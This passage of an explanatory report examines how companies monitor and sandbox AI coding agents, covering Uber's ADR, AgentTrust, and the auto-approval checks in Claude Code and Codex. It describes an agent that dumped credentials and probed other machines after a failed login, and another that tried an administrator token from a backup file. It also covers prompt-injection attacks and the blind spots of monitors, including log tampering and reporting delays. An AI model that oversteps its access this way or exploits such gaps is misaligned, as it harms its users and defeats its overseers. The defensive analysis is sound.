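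The paper's introduction refers to "206 detected across 212 unique credentials", which wrongly suggests that the check missed only six. The trade-press article *It's 11 PM; do you know what your agents are up to?* repeats this misreading, reporting that Uber blocked 97.2% of the secrets that were about to leave its laptops. Six false alarms in hundreds of thousands of sessions is still a very good record for a filter that can interrupt people's work. But the filter matches text patterns and uses no language model, so its success isn't evidence for ADR's two-stage detector. It also would have had nothing to catch in the Jira attack, because the employee's prompt contained no credential.

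Li and colleagues describe two attacks that ADR detected at Uber, both of them staged. One was the Jira case. In the other, an internal exercise, the attacker connected a shell tool to an employee's assistant and then typed a prompt that presented a malicious command as a sandbox test. Hu and colleagues call prompt injection "surprisingly rare" in production and recommend no action against it for now. They credit the companies that train the models for its rarity. They may be right, but their count would not include injections that ADR missed. They are more worried about malicious packages, which they say are becoming more common, and they have found skills that collect more information from developers' machines than the skills need.

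Agents can also cause trouble without an attacker. In one example, an agent couldn't log in because a certificate had expired. It should have asked the user to sign in again. Instead it dumped credentials, set off alerts in Uber's endpoint software, found SSH keys and began exploring other development machines. Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli, wrote of endpoint software that "the intent, the thing that separates malicious from benign, is invisible". In this example, an analyst responding to the alerts could see from the session record that the agent had been trying to get past a failed login.

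### An hour's delay and a record that the agent writes

The sensor runs hourly, so an action takes half an hour on average, and up to an hour, to reach Uber's servers. The analysis adds little delay, since it took less than 38 seconds for 95% of benchmark tasks. An agent can read a key and send it away within seconds, so ADR will usually report such a theft after it has happened. A late alert still has some value. After the Nx attack, most of the leaked GitHub tokens worked for more than a day, so owners alerted within an hour could have revoked them.

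Uber could probably shorten the delay. A sensor that takes 0.182 seconds per run could run every minute and be active only 0.3% of the time. But the models would then have to judge unfinished sessions, and a session's later steps sometimes explain its earlier ones. Preventing the theft would require a check before the agent acts.

The delay matters more because ADR relies on the agent's own records, which programs running under the developer's account can change. A hijacked agent could delete or rewrite them before the sensor's next run. Uber could look for machines where endpoint software recorded a running agent but the sensor found no session, though a carefully edited file would escape this check. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) proposes sending events straight to an isolated log that the agent can't reach.

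Even an accurate record leaves out much of what a command does. Sysdig, which sells a competing product, counts about seven processes for each action in an agent's log, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026). Hu and colleagues mention agents that write software which then streams data out of the company.

The sensor also doesn't cover every agent. It needs a reader for each record format, and Hu and colleagues note that new tools kept arriving with their own formats. An agent built by an employee from a short script may save no history, so ADR would have nothing to read.

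Like AgentSight's judging model, ADR's models read the attacker's text, such as the planted Jira ticket, and that text could mislead them. Li and colleagues recognise this danger, so they keep their models and prompts at fixed versions and rerun the benchmarks before changing either. This protects against an update that makes ADR worse, but it wouldn't stop a new text that fools the current version.

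### The employees' prompts

ADR can compare an action with a request only because Uber collects what its employees type. The records also hold the model's replies and the results of tool calls, which can include source code, customer data and the contents of any file the agent opened. Anthropic notes that if a command prints a credential, the credential ends up in Claude Code's transcript. ADR, which Uber built to find leaked secrets, therefore gathers copies of many of them in one place.

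Uber keeps the records for 13 months, more than twelve times as long as Claude Code keeps them on the laptop by default. Only security staff have access to them, the data is encrypted in transit, and software removes secrets from the stored records "where possible". Uber's legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before deployment. These are reasonable precautions, but automatic removal will miss some secrets, just as the prompt filter presumably does. If the production system uses outside models, as the published tests did, an employee's conversation with one company's agent could reach another AI company that the employee never chose to use.

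The sensor also picks up activity that has little to do with security. Hu and colleagues found that a significant number of sessions were for personal use, which they list under "side hustles". They advise companies to monitor these sessions rather than block them by default, unless they involve company data, company code or a lot of computing. This is lenient, but it means Uber's security staff can see which employees are working on private projects and read what they asked. People may also write less frankly to an agent when they know their employer stores the conversation, and vaguer requests give the monitor less to compare the agent's actions with.

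Other tools can collect less. Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* (2026) describes a free program that records agents' activity in full by default but can be set to leave out prompts, command output or code changes. Another setting removes sensitive text on the laptop first. Sage, a free tool that checks an agent's actions on the machine itself, keeps commands and source code local and sends out only hashes of web addresses and packages, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source tool Sage puts a security layer between AI agents and the OS* (2026). Sage's makers also use the abbreviation ADR, but the tool is unrelated to Uber's system.

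A company could also collect prompts and delete them within days unless the session raises an alert. The two models would still have the request when they judged the session, and the company would store far less private text. But analysts could no longer go back over old sessions when they learn of a new attack months later. Leaving prompts out entirely, as Elastic did, would be a bigger drawback, because ADR would have no request to compare actions with.

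## Checking and confining commands before they run

Uber's monitor usually reports a theft after it happens, but other safeguards can stop a harmful command in time. The developer can refuse the command at a permission prompt, or a program can check and refuse it automatically. A sandbox lets the command start, but the operating system then blocks it from using any file or connection outside the agent's limits.

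Agents combine these methods differently. Codex normally works in a sandbox and requests approval only when an action needs to go beyond it. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a model judges shell commands before they run, except those a narrow rule already allows.

### Approval by habit

Anthropic's study showed how readily people approve dangerous commands at the prompt, and many developers also approve commands in advance. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover a general-purpose interpreter, which can run almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rules among a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI.

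Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. People may read a plan more carefully because it concerns the work they care about. Some of the difference must also come from developers who reject safe plans because they want the job done another way.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that developers who constantly have to approve actions may start approving risky ones without reviewing them. It also rejects the common practice of letting one approval cover every later use of an action that breaks the sandbox's limits. Asking every time for every command would make careless approval more likely, so NVIDIA wants to keep prompts rare by having the sandbox allow routine work without asking.

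A recorded approval shows an investigator that the developer had a chance to refuse the command, but not that they read it. Under a standing rule, one approval may cover hundreds of later commands. Some agents may not record approvals at all. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, looked for a log of security-relevant actions and decisions in 40 coding agents. They confirmed one in 22, of which 20 have it on by default. In the other 18, they found no log or couldn't tell.

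### How AgentTrust judges a command

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an open-source program, written by an independent researcher, that judges each of an agent's actions before it runs. The agent's software gives the program a record of the action, which has no field reserved for the developer's request. Its seven fields are the type of action, the tool's name, a plain-language description, the parameters, the exact text of the command or web address, the time and an optional session identifier.

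A shell replaces abbreviations and decodes some text before it runs anything, so one operation can be written in many ways, and a rule that looks for the usual wording may miss the others. AgentTrust therefore normalises the command first, rewriting it into plainer versions closer to what the shell would run, without running any of them. It then tests the original and every rewritten version against 42 risk patterns and 170 rules. The most severe match decides the verdict, so an extra version can make the verdict stricter but never more lenient.

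The four possible verdicts are:

- **Allow:** the action runs. This is also the default when nothing matches, though a company can change that.
- **Warn:** the action runs, but AgentTrust flags it.
- **Block:** the action doesn't run.
- **Review:** the action waits for a person or another policy. AgentTrust also returns this verdict if it fails internally, so a fault doesn't let commands through.

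In Yang's examples, AgentTrust should allow an agent to delete a project's downloaded packages but block it from deleting the whole disk. It should only warn when the agent opens a settings file that often contains passwords, so the agent would still get any passwords in it. AgentTrust also checks for dangerous sequences, such as reading a secret, encoding it and sending it out, but this made no difference in the tests because Yang cleared the history after each action.

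Yang tested AgentTrust on a set of 300 invented actions and another of 630. On the smaller set, it gave the right verdict 95.0% of the time. This overstates its accuracy, because Yang labelled these actions and used them to develop the rules. An early version with 22 rules gave the right verdict on 44.3% of the same set.

Yang wrote the larger set after freezing the rules, but added a rule whenever an action exposed a gap in them and kept that action in the test. Yang acknowledges that the result doesn't measure performance on unseen commands. The paper also gives two accuracy figures for this set, 96.7% and 95.4%. On the smaller set, a similar difference came from four extra rules that recognise invented website names in the test, and these rules may explain the difference here too.

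The error counts below follow from Yang's percentages. A false alarm is any verdict other than "allow" on a harmless action, and a miss is a dangerous action that AgentTrust lets run, with or without a warning.

| Set-up | Test set | False alarms | Misses | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 300 actions | 3 of 133 | 7 of 129 | 1.7 milliseconds |
| Rules only | 630 actions | 4 of 188 | 22 of 344 | 2.0 milliseconds |
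| Rules and a language model | 300 actions | 12 of 133 | 1 of 129 | 1.5 seconds |
| Rules and a language model | 630 actions | 9 of 188 | 1 of 344 | 8.6 milliseconds |

The language model checks everything that the rules don't block. It catches most of what they miss but raises more false alarms. The delay of 8.6 milliseconds is misleading because the rules immediately blocked just over half of that set, and the remaining actions took about 1.6 seconds each. Nearly every action on a developer's machine is harmless, so nearly every action would be delayed that long.

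Even a 2% false-alarm rate could be tiresome. Elastic's log averaged roughly 200 events a day per machine, so each developer would get about four false alarms a day. The real rate could be higher or lower, since Yang didn't test AgentTrust on a developer's ordinary work.

Normalising the commands reduced the number of dangerous actions the rules missed from 54 to 22 on the larger set, where about 95 actions were disguised. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that a June 2026 survey by the security company Adversa AI found text-matching filters unreliable in 10 of 11 open-source agents.

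AgentTrust runs inside the agent's own process, which Yang assumes is intact. An altered agent could skip the check. The assumption is reasonable for planted text, which changes the model's requests but not the harness. It is much weaker when malware launches the agent with settings the malware chose, as in the Nx attack. AgentTrust also judges a command by its text, and in 0DIN's test that text would have been only an ordinary-looking setup command.

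For each action, AgentTrust reports its verdict, the rules and patterns that matched, and an explanation. If the company stores these reports where the agent can't change them, an investigator can see why AgentTrust allowed or blocked a command.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex use language models to approve actions automatically. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the model checking Claude Code's actions receives the developer's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad command, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the checking model directly. But the checking model also can't tell where the agent got a detail that the developer never mentioned. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the model can't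 tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

Codex's reviewer receives tool results and the agent's messages to the developer, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. These give it more context but also expose it to text planted by an attacker. The reviewer judges only actions that need permission to exceed the agent's limits.

Both companies have published error rates:

| Published by | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions refused |
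|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 10,000 real tool calls by its staff | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | – |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | The 1,053 dangerous commands from its study of testers | 11% | – |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Artificial cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% | – |
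| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% | – |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Real requests that OpenAI's users had approved | – | 0.9% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because the cases were real mistakes by an agent trying to help. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed change, and the model might take this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

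OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload files. It rises to 9.8% when the test also includes destructive deletions and tampering with data, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses weren't serious. The 0.9% isn't strictly a false-alarm rate, because users approve almost everything and the reviewer may have been right to refuse some of the requests they approved.

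Even a low false-alarm rate per action can affect many sessions. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, the check refuses at least one action in about 10% of sessions, and treats this as evidence that the check is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions would have about a 10% chance of a refusal even if every action were harmless.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models with the automatic check on, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the check had almost nothing to stop. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative about automatic approval because many more attacks succeeded without it. Codex's reviewer reduced the attack success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%.

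Zhu and colleagues also found that some review is much better than none. They ran two tasks with planted instructions in six coding agents, all using the same model. The attacks achieved 95.6% of their goals when the agents skipped approval, and 29.2% when a separate model reviewed the requests. No people reviewed the requests, so the test doesn't show how well a developer would have done.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of a less favourable independent test. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich reportedly gave Claude Code deliberately varied requests, some of them vague. Of 142 actions that should have been stopped, 115 went ahead, a miss rate of 81%. This rate covers whole sessions, so it may include file edits that Claude Code never sends to the check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic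 and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that researchers at the AI Now Institute showed in July 2026 that automatic approval can misjudge a harmful command.

By 12 November 2026, automatic approval had become the default mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Companies can still set rules that forbid an action or always require a prompt for approval. Claude Code applies these rules before it consults the model, so the limits are firm. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

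Codex's reviewer gives a reason for each decision, which may help an investigator understand why a command ran. By default, Codex keeps the reviewer's session transcripts in the developer's home folder, where they are as exposed to tampering as other session records.

### The limits NVIDIA calls mandatory

NVIDIA considers three limits mandatory for coding agents:

- **Network access:** the agent can connect only to known, approved hosts. This makes it harder to send out stolen data or give an attacker a remote shell.
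- **Files outside the workspace:** the agent can't write outside the folder it is working in. Some files in a developer's home folder run automatically, so changing one could let an attacker's code run outside the sandbox.
- **Configuration files:** the agent can't change these anywhere, even inside the workspace. They can name programs that the agent's software starts outside the sandbox, or contain instructions that steer later sessions.

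NVIDIA would let a developer approve some exceptions to the first two limits, but not to the ban on changing the agent's configuration files. Only the developer should change those files, by hand. Company-wide bans on access to the most sensitive files and hosts should apply even if the developer approves an exception.

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits because the agent's own software can check a command only before it starts. Once the command starts another program, the agent's software can't see or control what that program does. The operating system's limits cover every program in the sandbox, no matter how it was started. In 0DIN's test, for example, a network limit would have blocked the connection to the attacker's server.

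Zhu and colleagues tested similar limits against planted instructions. Isolating agents from the network reduced the share of attack goals achieved from 57.1% to 0.8%. The share of legitimate requirements met also fell by 24.5 percentage points, almost entirely because some of the work needed the network. Restricting which files agents could use cut attack success by 48.1 percentage points with no loss of legitimate work.

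These tests favour the limits, because Zhu and colleagues designed each group of attacks around the mechanism they were testing. A company could allow more legitimate work by approving the hosts its developers need, but an attacker might be able to send data through those hosts too. Zhu and colleagues didn't separately test a ban on changing configuration files. Such a ban could block legitimate updates if it covered an agent's memory, since the strict controls Chen and colleagues tried also stopped an approved update.

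A sandbox can also fail. Zhu and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that network isolation failed during their own security evaluations.

### What a refused action shows

A sandbox makes monitoring easier because each attempt to cross its boundary is a definite event. An analyst can notice that an agent tried to write outside its folder without knowing how often it normally reads files. The log can record the program, the time, and the file or host that the sandbox blocked.

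Trębacz and colleagues give an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At these rates, a company with 1,000 developers whose agents each took 200 actions a day would have about 14,400 requests to leave the sandbox a day, but only 140 refusals. An analyst team could plausibly sort through the refusals, but not every request.

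*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gives an example of what such a refusal can reveal. An agent tried seven times to use an administrative function of a simulated service, using more than one credential, including an administrator's token from a backup file. A gate in front of the service refused every attempt and logged it. The requests never reached the service, so its own log was empty, and an investigator who collected only that log would have missed the episode. The agent mentioned the refusals in its final message, but a hijacked agent might not.

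A refusal shows that an agent tried something forbidden, but an attacker may not have been behind it. Codex's blocked attempts to download Python at one of Sophos's customers were almost certainly harmless. If the sandbox is too tight for ordinary work, harmless refusals will also make the important ones hard to spot. OpenAI advises companies to fix this by adding narrow exceptions for the folders and commands they use regularly, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more.

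Repeated refusals deserve more attention. OpenAI tells Codex not to seek the same result by another route after a refusal, and interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. An alert when either agent reaches these limits would identify agents that keep trying after a refusal.

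### Inside the permitted area

In OpenAI's illustration, the 9,280 actions that stayed inside the sandbox never reached the reviewer. Claude Code's automatic check similarly lets the agent edit files in the project folder without consulting the model. Anthropic reasons that developers can review these edits later in the project's change history, but that works only if someone reads them carefully before running the code.

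A hijacked agent can do serious damage without leaving the permitted area. It can add a flaw to the project's code, which the developer may later run outside the sandbox with full access. It can also read passwords stored in the project and send them to an approved host. NVIDIA's guidance expressly excludes wrong or manipulated agent output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. In NVIDIA's own test with Codex, the ban on changing configuration files should have stopped the malicious library from planting its instructions. But if the same instructions had reached Codex another way, the sandbox would have let Codex add the five-minute delay, because Codex's job was to change that program.

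Many security rules depend on what a file contains or what an action means, not on where the action takes place. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules in CLAUDE.md files, which hold standing instructions for Claude Code, with the agent's built-in controls. An automatic classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, and human labels suggest the true share is well below that. For example, "Never commit secrets" has no match because a permission rule can block a command or access to a file but doesn't inspect the text the agent is about to save. A sandbox doesn't inspect that text either, so one that lets an agent update its memory allows harmful notes as well as useful ones.

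A company can reduce what a hijacked agent finds inside the permitted area. NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets out of the agent's environment and clearing sandboxes so that old code and credentials don't accumulate. An attacker would then have less to steal but could still use the agent to change the code.
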